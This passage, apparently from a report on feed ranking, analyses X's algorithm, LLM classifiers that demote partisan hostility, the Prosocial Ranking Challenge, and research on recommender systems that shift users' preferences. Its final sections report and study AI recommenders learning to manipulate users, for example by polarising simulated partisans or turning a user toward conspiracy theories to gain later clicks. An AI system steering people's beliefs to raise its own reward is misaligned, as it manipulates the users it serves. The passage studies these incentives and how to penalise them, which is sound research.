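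The new system uses technology from the Grok language model in two components. Phoenix has an architecture based on Grok, but it only predicts what users will do and does not judge whether a post is honest. A separate component processes posts as they arrive and enforces X's policies, using a version of Grok that can read text and images. This component could in principle supply a score for manipulation, but the ranking formula in xAI's *X algorithm* has no term for manipulative content.

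Removing the hand-written features also makes the system harder to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it seems. He says earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas the new one leaves the selection to a trained model. The code shows that a reply has a weight of 5, but Phoenix's predictions about which posts a given person will reply to depend on what it learned in training.

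### Weights compared with classifiers

Changing a weight takes little work, and an operator can reverse it in minutes. It also lets the platform avoid saying which posts it disapproves of. Cunningham thinks platforms demote posts with engagement patterns that tend to accompany hate speech or misinformation partly because they don't want to look like judges of content. He finds the practice odd, because it would seem more efficient to feed those patterns into a classifier along with other evidence and demote posts based on its output.

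Changing the engagement weights can only separate posts that people respond to differently. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a factory has poisoned a river, and a hoaxer invents the same story about another factory. If the ranking model predicts the same likes, angry reactions, replies and shares for both, they get the same score whatever the weights are. Setting the weight on angry reactions to zero demotes the true report as much as the hoax. Lowering the reply weight likewise demotes a serious argument about a new tax along with an insult that starts a fight. A classifier can use other evidence, such as the wording or the publisher's record, although a well-written hoax may fool it too.

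Reweighting also leaves publishers free to pursue whatever engagement still counts. On Facebook, angry readers could comment or share instead of tapping the angry face, and both could earn the post more points than the emoji ever did. Before Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, a lone full stop was worth 15 likes. To close that loophole, Facebook had to decide which comments were real, so it was judging content again, in the replies instead of the posts.

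A platform can keep the weight on replies and demote only the posts that a classifier labels hostile. Researchers have tried this kind of demotion on X without the company's help, using a language model to score posts for partisan hostility.

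## Demoting partisan hostility on X with a language-model classifier

The classifier in that experiment builds on laboratory work reported in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the term "societal objective function" for a method that turns a concept social scientists already measure with surveys into a score for ranking posts. Jia and colleagues chose antidemocratic attitudes, which political scientists had measured in a study of about 32,000 people. The measure covers eight attitudes, from dislike of the other party's supporters to support for political violence.

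### From survey questions to a score

The survey questions measure people's attitudes, for example how comfortable they are having close friends who support the other party. To apply the measure to posts, Jia and colleagues wrote rules and rated each post from 1 to 3 on how strongly it would promote each attitude in its readers. The rating for partisan animosity depends on whether a post contains partisan name-calling and whether it contains emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets a 1, a post with one of them gets a 2, and a post with both gets a 3. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

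Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts this way. Their agreement on the total score was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also suits graded ratings. This is far higher than the agreement raters reach with most propaganda codebooks, though these two raters had written the rules themselves.

Jia and colleagues then put the same rules into eight prompts for GPT-4, one per attitude, and asked it for a rating and a reason. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals and were off by about 1.2 points on average. Alpha for the totals was 0.78, but agreement on the separate attitudes varied widely:

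| Attitude | What the post would promote | Alpha, GPT-4 and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | Violence against the other side | 0.73 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Refusing to work with the other party | 0.69 |
| Social distance | Avoiding personal contact with the other side | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.61 |
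| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Doubting facts that favour the other side | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Overlooking a candidate's undemocratic behaviour to help one's own party win | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles for partisan gain | −0.09 |

Agreement on undemocratic practices was no better than chance. The rating rule for this attitude may partly explain this. A post gets a 2 for name-calling or emotional language, even if it supports nothing undemocratic, and a 3 only if it contains name-calling and emotional language and also supports an undemocratic practice. A calmly worded post that urges a governor to ignore the courts fits none of the three ratings. The total is therefore a better measure of hostile language than of opposition to democracy.

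### Six feeds in the laboratory

Before using GPT-4 to rank posts, Jia and colleagues tested whether ranking by the human ratings affected readers. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six versions of a mock social media feed, or to no feed. Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. The researchers reversed these scores so that higher numbers mean more animosity.

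| Feed | Animosity compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Most antidemocratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced by prodemocratic ones | −4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts hidden behind a content warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Liberal and conservative sources in balance | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Demoting antidemocratic posts reduced animosity compared with the engagement feed, but so did showing the newest posts first. People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity. The engagement feed was cruder than a real one because it ranked posts by their total number of likes, comments and other interactions instead of predicting what each person would respond to.

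The statistical evidence from this first test is fairly weak. Jia and colleagues write that they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the p-values they report for the first two feeds, 0.02 and 0.04, are about what an uncorrected test would give. This makes the replication with 558 people more important. In it, average animosity was 69.3 with the feed ordered by GPT-4's scores, 69.0 with the feed ordered by human ratings and 74.8 with the engagement feed. GPT-4's mistakes on individual attitudes apparently made little difference to the result.

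None of the feeds in the first test changed people's support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting the result of an election their party has lost. Jia and colleagues had expected demotion to reduce that support too.

### Re-ranking X from inside the browser

A mock feed shows everyone the same set of posts, and participants read it once. Testing a ranking method on a real platform generally requires the platform's collaboration, which companies rarely give (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues avoided the need for X's collaboration by re-ranking its feed after it had left X's servers.

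Participants installed an extension for Chrome or Edge. Whenever they opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts from X and passed it to the researchers' server. A small encoder picked out the political posts, using a broad definition that included social issues, news and current events. GPT-3.5, an older and faster model than GPT-4, then checked each political post for the eight attitudes. Jia and colleagues had found that its ratings matched those of human raters about as well as GPT-4's did. The server flagged posts that expressed at least four of the eight and returned the feed in a new order. This added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed.

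The researchers could not subtract a penalty from X's ranking scores, because they didn't have those scores. Instead they moved each flagged post down by a number of places:

places moved = position × number of attitudes × 10

A post in third place that expressed five attitudes moved down 150 places. Half of the participants viewed fewer than about 94 posts a day, so many would never have reached it. But among posts with the same number of attitudes, those X ranked highest moved down the least. A post that expressed four attitudes moved down 40 places from first place but 400 from tenth.

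Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. One demoted flagged posts, and the other inserted high-scoring posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning in the past 24 hours. The researchers left feeds unchanged for the first three days to measure each participant's baseline, and the re-ranking then ran for seven days. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and required at least 5% of the posts in each participant's feed to be political.

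### Two degrees warmer, two degrees colder

Before re-ranking began, about a third of the posts people saw were political, and about a third of those met the threshold, so flagged posts made up 10.6% of the feed. The table compares each treatment group with its control group. Feelings are in points on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
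|---|---|---|
| People who completed the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

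The intervals for warmth in the survey after the experiment only just exclude zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two experiments support each other, since more hostility made people colder and less made them warmer. The effects also appeared in surveys inside the feed.

The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the surveys shown in the feed. When participants later reported how often they had felt these emotions over the past week, the groups did not differ significantly. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist on the team, told Stanford University (2025) that polarizing posts can hijack people's attention by making them feel bad the moment they see them. The in-feed results are consistent with her claim that the posts make people feel bad, but the surveys did not measure attention.

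Removing nearly all flagged posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, which is odd. The inserted posts came from the highest-scoring ones available, so each may have had a stronger effect than a typical flagged post. The intervals are also wide enough that the two effects could differ a lot.

Participants may have felt warmer partly because they saw less politics in general. If other posts filled the gaps in their usual proportions, demotion would have cut the political share of the feed from 32% to about 25%. A third experiment that demoted the same number of mild political posts would help separate the effect of seeing less hostility from the effect of seeing less politics.

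Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes to roughly three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States. This does not mean that a week of re-ranking undoes three years of change. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says the effects might fade or build up over time. The six-month test in Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* is better suited to finding out.

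The result seems to conflict with the experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which a chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), thinks the results are compatible. He says that changing which sources people see often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. His explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and length.

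### Did people use X less?

In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. In the reduced-exposure experiment, people with the re-ranked feed opened X 1.49 times a day and liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 1.53 times and 4.96% in the control group. Time spent, replies and reposts did not change significantly either.

The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science with the same number of participants and similar effects on warmth. But its engagement results seem less reassuring for platforms. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people with reduced exposure spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw.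 The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

Total likes can fall while the like rate rises. Someone who views 100 posts and likes 5% of them gives five likes, while someone who views 80 and likes 6% gives 4.8. This does not fully explain the difference between the two versions, because the preprint found no significant difference in time spent where the later version found a reduction, and the preprint also found a lower like rate with reduced exposure. Demotion probably reduces engagement somewhat, but these experiments were too small to measure the effect precisely. A platform may care about a 1% fall in time spent, and 727 people whose daily use varies widely are far too few to detect one.

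### What the thermometer adds

The 91.2% reduction on X has the same weakness as Seznam.cz's clickbait figures, since it counts only posts that the classifier recognised. The thermometer readings don't have this problem, because they come from the participants. If the classifier had flagged the wrong posts, participants probably wouldn't have become warmer in one experiment and colder in the other.

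Participants could still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This seems unlikely to explain much, because 74.2% said they had not noticed any effect of the extension, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a classifier can find posts that affect how people feel about their political opponents, and that demoting those posts changes those feelings. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because the classifier scored hostility. For example, the extension would demote an invented post such as "Republicans are scum, they lie about everything, and nobody should befriend them or work with them", which is openly hostile and could easily express four of the eight attitudes. Another invented post, "Your voter file shows no donation. Final notice before midnight", tries to get money by falsely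 suggesting an official deadline. The extension would not demote it, because it expresses none of the eight attitudes.

The threshold also catches some kinds of hostility more readily than others. Piccardi and colleagues found that partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to occur together, and these four are enough to flag a post. Support for violence, undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates formed a separate group of three, too few to flag a post. A post that calls for violence but expresses none of the other attitudes would score one and not be demoted.

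### Whose idea of democracy?

An obvious objection is that the eight attitudes build political judgements into the feed. Suppose a woman posts that her party should reject a budget deal because it cuts disability benefits. She is opposing bipartisan cooperation, and many people would say she is right to. That alone would not get her post demoted, but if she also expresses anger at the other party and disputes its figures, the post is close to the threshold. Judging whether someone evaluates facts in a biased way also requires a view of what the facts are. It is easy to establish who won the 2020 election but much harder to establish the effects of a new tax.

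The classifier flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. The gap may reflect differences in the posts rather than bias in the classifier. Piccardi and colleagues describe the method as bipartisan because they detected no difference between the parties in how re-ranking affected readers. But that doesn't show whether the classifier treats authors from both parties fairly.

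Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already encode values, usually implicitly, by ranking posts for engagement or time spent. Their method makes these values explicit and adjustable. They present antidemocratic attitudes as one example among many, and suggest that the public could help choose other values. They also took the eight attitudes from published research.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an engagement ranking is neutral. Critics can also read the prompts and object to particular wording, which they can't do with a model that has learned from clicks. But it doesn't settle who should choose the attitudes and the threshold, and a platform's owner could use the same method to demote criticism of a government.

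Demotion can also escape objections because people don't see it. In the laboratory, content warnings made participants significantly more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech, while demotion and removal did not. Jia told Northeastern University that, because of concerns about censorship, the team removed nothing from participants' feeds on X. Yet for most readers, moving a post down by hundreds of places has nearly the same effect as removing it. Participants in the experiment had agreed to some re-ranking. If a platform re-ranked posts to change how its users feel about other people, and didn't tell them, the influence would be covert, which is one of the usual marks of manipulation.

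### Authors who never knew

As in the Seznam.cz tests, writers had little reason to change their posts to avoid demotion, since only a few hundred readers saw the re-ranked feed, for one week. The results therefore apply to posts that were not written to evade the classifier.

If X adopted the method, users could easily avoid the penalty. A post in fifth place that expresses four attitudes moves down 200 places, but one that expresses three doesn't move. A user could drop one attitude, for instance by cutting a line about not befriending the other side, and keep the insults. Jia and colleagues published their prompts, so users could also test different wordings before posting. A penalty that rises gradually with the score would make such small edits less effective. The classifier also reads only text, including link previews and quoted posts, so a user could put the hostile part in a picture.

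## Promoting constructive posts as well as demoting toxic ones: the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A penalty moves some posts down, but the posts that replace them are still ranked by engagement. A platform could also choose which posts to move up. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose bridging-based ranking, which rewards content that increases understanding and trust between opposing groups. The aim is to make conflict more constructive, not to make everyone agree.

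One way to find constructive posts is to measure diverse approval, or approval from people who usually disagree. By this measure, a post with 20 likes from Democrats and 20 from Republicans ranks above one with 60 from Democrats and none from Republicans, despite having fewer likes in total. Alternatively, a classifier can detect constructive wording, which works before anyone has reacted. Giving bridging more weight in the ranking means giving engagement less, but Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how much the two conflict.

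*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested both promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones on Facebook, X and Reddit. The study of 9,386 people ran for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election and compared five alternative rankers with the platforms' own.

### Five rankers

As in the ten-day experiment on X, a browser extension intercepted each feed and a server re-ranked it. The extension usually collected the first 45 to 50 posts. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The control group's feeds passed through the same server with the same delay, so differences in speed could not affect the comparison.

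Two of the rankers used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017 it has scored comments for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw later added experimental classifiers for "bridging" attributes such as compassion and curiosity. One ranker, *Uprank Bridging*, sorted posts and comments by their average score on six of these attributes. The other, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, also subtracted scores for negative attributes. Jigsaw partly funded these two arms, and its staff built the classifiers and co-wrote the paper.

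The other three rankers won a competition judged by academics:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that GPT-4o rated as ideologically surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that GPT-4o mini predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The team did not systematically check these predictions.
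- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings, up to 15% of what a user saw in a day.

### The formula

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* combined 15 classifier scores:

S = B − ½P − ½T

| Part | Calculation |
|---|---|
| B (bridging) | Average of reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity |
| P ("persuasion") | Average of three numbers: fearmongering, stereotyping, and the mean of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation |
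| T (toxicity) | Average of toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat |

Affinity means pointing to shared interests or outlooks, and alienation includes "us versus them" framing. Scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation are grouped as one item in P because their classifiers gave strongly correlated scores.

Fearmongering comes closest to manipulation, since Jigsaw defines it as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue. Scapegoating is also close, because it means blaming someone for other people's faults, especially when this is expedient. Stereotyping and alienation can serve manipulation, but the people who write such posts often believe them, and moral outrage may be justified. Insults, identity attacks and threats are mostly open hostility. None of the 15 attributes covers clickbait, engagement bait or a false deadline in a fundraising message.

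Unlike the earlier penalty formula, this one has no engagement term, so engagement affected only which posts the platform supplied for re-ranking. On average, re-ranking moved an item by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50. Shuffling a long list at random moves items by about a third of its length on average, so little of the platform's order can have survived. The study had no group with randomly shuffled feeds, which would have shown how much of any effect came from disrupting the platform's ranking.

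### What an average can hide

Jigsaw's bridging attributes originally included nuance. Stray and colleagues removed it from both rankers because the classifier mostly responded to comment length, which they blame on poor training data. They also dropped profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language from the negative attributes because those classifiers flagged too many constructive posts.

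The nuance classifier had looked fine on test data, with an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it would score a random comment with nuance above a random one without it 88% of the time. The classifiers for reasoning and curiosity (both 0.87) and affinity (0.86) did slightly worse and stayed in the formula. Their AUCs don't show whether they have the same fault.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, provide some evidence that length affects the average too. They ranked comments about campus protests by all seven bridging attributes, including nuance, and noted that longer texts get higher scores. The ranking still served people with varied opinions well. Only 4% of participants agreed with none of its top eight comments, compared with 15% under diverse approval. However, a model had inferred much of this agreement, and Revel and colleagues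 suspect that the model may also have favoured longer texts.

Averaging also assumes that scores for different attributes are comparable, which the training labels make doubtful. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024), which used similar attributes, a comment that six out of ten raters called constructive got a label of 0.6. A higher label means that more raters noticed the attribute, not that the comment had more of it. And if reasoning scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 while affinity scores range from 0.4 to 0.5, reasoning can change a post's average score eight times as much as affinity can, even though both have a weight of one sixth.

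Three invented posts, with invented scores, show what the formula can reward:

| Post | B | P | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A furious but accurate report that a factory has poisoned a river | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| "Bins go out on Tuesday this week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fraudulent appeal with a moving story about a sick child | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |

The fraud ranks first because its compassion and personal story outweigh its fearmongering. The notice about bins has no constructive qualities, but it ranks above the river report. *Uprank Bridging*, which uses only B, would reverse that order, so in this case the bland text ranks higher because the negative attributes are subtracted. Stray and colleagues don't report whether feeds became blander.

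The toxicity scores also have problems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. One of them compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, and the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. If that limit applied here too, insults later in a long post would not have affected its toxicity score.

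### Less polarized, by a little

Stray and colleagues decided in advance to pool all five rankers, which gives more statistical power than testing each one alone. The table shows their pooled results, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Change against control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization, in standard deviations | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
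| Reported experiences on the platforms, in standard deviations | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Minutes a day on Facebook | −0.37 | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Minutes a day on Reddit | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.05 |
| Minutes a day on X | +0.32 | +0.17 to +0.47 |

The polarization index measures the gap between how people feel about their own side and the other side, using feeling thermometers and questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40, but the interval for that change just includes zero. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither change was significant separately. The 2.1 degrees reported in the ten-day experiment refers only to warmth towards the other party, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

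The index of experiences included questions about whether people had learned something useful or seen content they considered bad for the world, much like Facebook's old survey question. The statistical evidence is stronger for the worsening of this index than for the fall in polarization. After a strict correction for testing ten primary outcomes, the worsening would still be significant (p is about 0.002), but the fall in polarization would not (p is about 0.02).

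The study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

### Did people really spend longer on X?

The extra time on X is the most surprising result, because platforms presumably tune their rankings to keep people there. Stray and colleagues conclude that X's ranking may not maximize engagement, and that a platform could therefore reduce polarization without losing money.

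However, the pooled figures for time seem to describe only the two Perspective rankers. They match the paper's separate results for that pair almost to the third decimal, while a simple average of all five rankers gives an increase on X of only 0.13 minutes. This may be because the Perspective rankers started about a month before the others, and the analysis counts the control group's days from that earlier start. People with the other three rankers may therefore have had no control participants at the same stage on the same date, and so would not have affected the estimate.

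Differences between the groups before re-ranking began could also explain part of the result. Among people with baseline data, the control group spent 6.5 minutes a day on X, and those who later got a new ranker spent 5.6. The analysis compares changes in minutes, so if everyone's use later fell by a third, the control group would lose 2.2 minutes and the others 1.9, which would look like a gain of 0.3 minutes from re-ranking. On Facebook the control group started lower, at 10.4 minutes against 11.4, so the same fall would look like a loss. The baseline differences can't explain the fall on Reddit and were not statistically significant, but the effects on time are small enough for them to matter.

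### Promotion with and without demotion

The table gives each ranker's results, again with 95% intervals.

| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experiences (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) | +0.15 (−0.02 to 0.33) |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) | +0.48 (0.31 to 0.65) |
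| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) | +0.36 (0.19 to 0.52) |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) | −0.51 (−0.66 to −0.35) |
| *Add News* | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) | +0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) |

Polarization fell significantly with demotion and not without it, but this does not show that demotion made the difference. The two estimates differ by 0.027 standard deviations, and a rough calculation that allows for the shared control group gives an interval for the difference from about −0.07 to 0.01, which includes zero. Stray and colleagues also say that the two rankers can't be statistically distinguished, though they think demotion may be important. They would have needed roughly five times as many people to detect a difference of this size reliably.

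The two rankers also overlap in what they demote. A feed has a fixed number of places, so moving respectful posts up moves other posts down. An insulting post probably scores low on respect and compassion already, so *Uprank Bridging* would demote it without a toxicity score. A clearer test would include a third ranker that only subtracts scores for negative attributes.

The difference in time on X is larger relative to its uncertainty. People whose feeds also demoted toxic posts spent about 0.33 minutes a day longer there than people whose feeds only promoted constructive ones, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier field experiment, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, in which removing toxic content reduced the time people spent on social media. Removing a post differs from demoting it, and the baseline problem may also affect this comparison.

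*Add News* reduced polarization about as much as *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did, without removing anything. However, both *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* made reported experiences worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may displace ones that people value. For a platform worried about its users' satisfaction, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the best of the five rankers, but this choice is made after seeing noisy results.

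### Who stayed, and what a platform could expect

More than 250,000 people began the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension, but only 9,386 met the study's conditions, which included keeping it for at least a week. About 53% of them answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys, held just before the election and just before the inauguration in January. The researchers received 16,823 responses to the sign-up survey but only 3,739 to the January one. Completion rates were almost the same in the treated and control groups, so dropout probably didn't create the difference in polarization. But people who keep a researcher's extension for months may react to a feed differently from other people.

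Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but the extension could not change what they saw in phone apps, so many got only part of the treatment. It is also unclear whether the effect on polarization extends beyond X. Among people who had not used X before re-ranking began, the estimate was −0.015, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.016.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. The new ranking would also apply on phones, less polarized users might share less hostile material, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. The argument about phones is fairly strong. The other two are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test them, and creators might instead learn to imitate whatever scores well on the classifiers.

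There is also a reason to expect a smaller effect. The Perspective rankers ignored engagement when ordering posts, which few companies would accept. A platform would more likely add S to its engagement score with a modest weight, which would move posts much less.

A platform that wanted to try this would need other classifiers. Perspective API still works for existing users, but it stopped taking new requests after February 2026 and will shut down after 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is not offering migration support. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to run the same two rankers again, and a substitute trained on different labels might order the same posts differently.

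## Penalising the change in the user instead of the content

The penalties so far all depend on what a post contains or how people react to it. None addresses the steering described at the start, in which a series of harmless posts gradually changes the person who sees them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalising shifts that differ from a baseline they consider safe. So far they have tested this only on simulated users.

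### Why steering users can pay

A short-sighted recommender shows whatever a user is most likely to engage with next. A long-horizon recommender tries to maximise engagement over many recommendations, usually through reinforcement learning. This approach has become more common, with work at YouTube and Meta, and it can lead a recommender to change what users like in order to increase their later engagement.

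*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. The second recommendation cancels the loss from the first, and from the third onwards the system has a net gain from having changed him.

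Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the causal-diagram test for incentives, described earlier, to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Designers want the system to earn rewards along the path from recommendation to clicks to reward. But another path runs through the user's interests to later clicks and rewards, so the system also has an incentive to change those interests. It doesn't need an explicit model of them, because it only has to learn that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks than others.

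Kasirzadeh and Evans call the result "user tampering". They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

They tested this with simulated users who each received 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, an effect the researchers based on studies of real social media users.

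Suppose each right-wing article raises this user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value (an invented figure). Showing 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average, if nothing else changed. Showing six right-wing articles first would earn only 0.6 clicks, but would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to about 71%, so the 24 left-wing articles that followed would earn about 17 clicks. A short-sighted system would never choose the right-wing articles, because each one is less likely to get a click.

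The system learned a similar strategy. It first identified which side a user was on, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, and for roughly the second half of the session showed articles the user now agreed with even more. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users, including some whose profiles did not appear in training, but not to centrists, whose interests it could not change.

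A much cruder strategy earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system learned to polarise users even though a safer strategy was available. But about a third of the random recommendations would also have come from the opposing side, so the crude strategy polarised partisan users a little by accident. Its rewards therefore don't show how well a system could do without any polarisation.

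### Short-sighted systems can steer too

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping recommenders short-sighted may not be enough to avoid the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A news recommender can do this by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away and attracting others. Either can make clicks easier to predict.

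Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A short-sighted recommender does not account for the later effects of its choices, so its incentive to steer users normally stays hidden, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

In their simulation, showing an article always made a user more interested in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers trained 20 short-sighted recommenders in parallel. In some runs they also used population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type.

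No recommender in these runs planned ahead. Some happened to change their users in ways that made later clicks easier to predict, and the selection process copied those recommenders. A company could produce the same effect by running long A/B tests and keeping whichever ranker has the best retention. Its engineers would then be selecting for influence on users, even if each ranker only predicted the next click.

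Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into their simulation, so it shows that selection can make those shifts larger, but not that real news readers change this way. The effect appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

### Estimating preferences from past choices

To penalise a shift in preferences, a platform first has to estimate it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers, and each item as a vector of the same length. The value the user gets from engaging with an item is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a user's preferences for science and celebrity news are (0.8, 0.6), an article purely about celebrities, (0, 1), has a value of 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

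Platforms can observe what they showed a user and what she chose, but not her preferences. The researchers therefore trained a user model on records of past recommendations and choices. The model uses a user's history to estimate her next preferences as a set of probabilities. An assumed formula converts these into a prediction of what she will choose next, and training adjusts the model to match its predictions to real choices.

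In the formula, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the recommendations multiplied by e^(β × value), where β sets how consistently people choose what they like. Suppose half of the recommendations have a value of 1 and the other half 0. The user then picks a higher-value item 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it interact with the user model. At each step, the recommender makes some recommendations, the user model picks one, and the researchers add the recommendations and the choice to the history. They run this simulation many times to estimate, before any real user sees the recommender's output, how users' preferences would change.

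### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Not every change is bad, and defining the bad ones directly would be very hard. Carroll and colleagues instead list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be particularly harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They use two:

- The user's preferences stay as they were at the start.
- The user's preferences develop as they would if all recommendations were random. The researchers call these "natural preference shifts".

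The distance between the actual preferences and a safe shift is

D(v) = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

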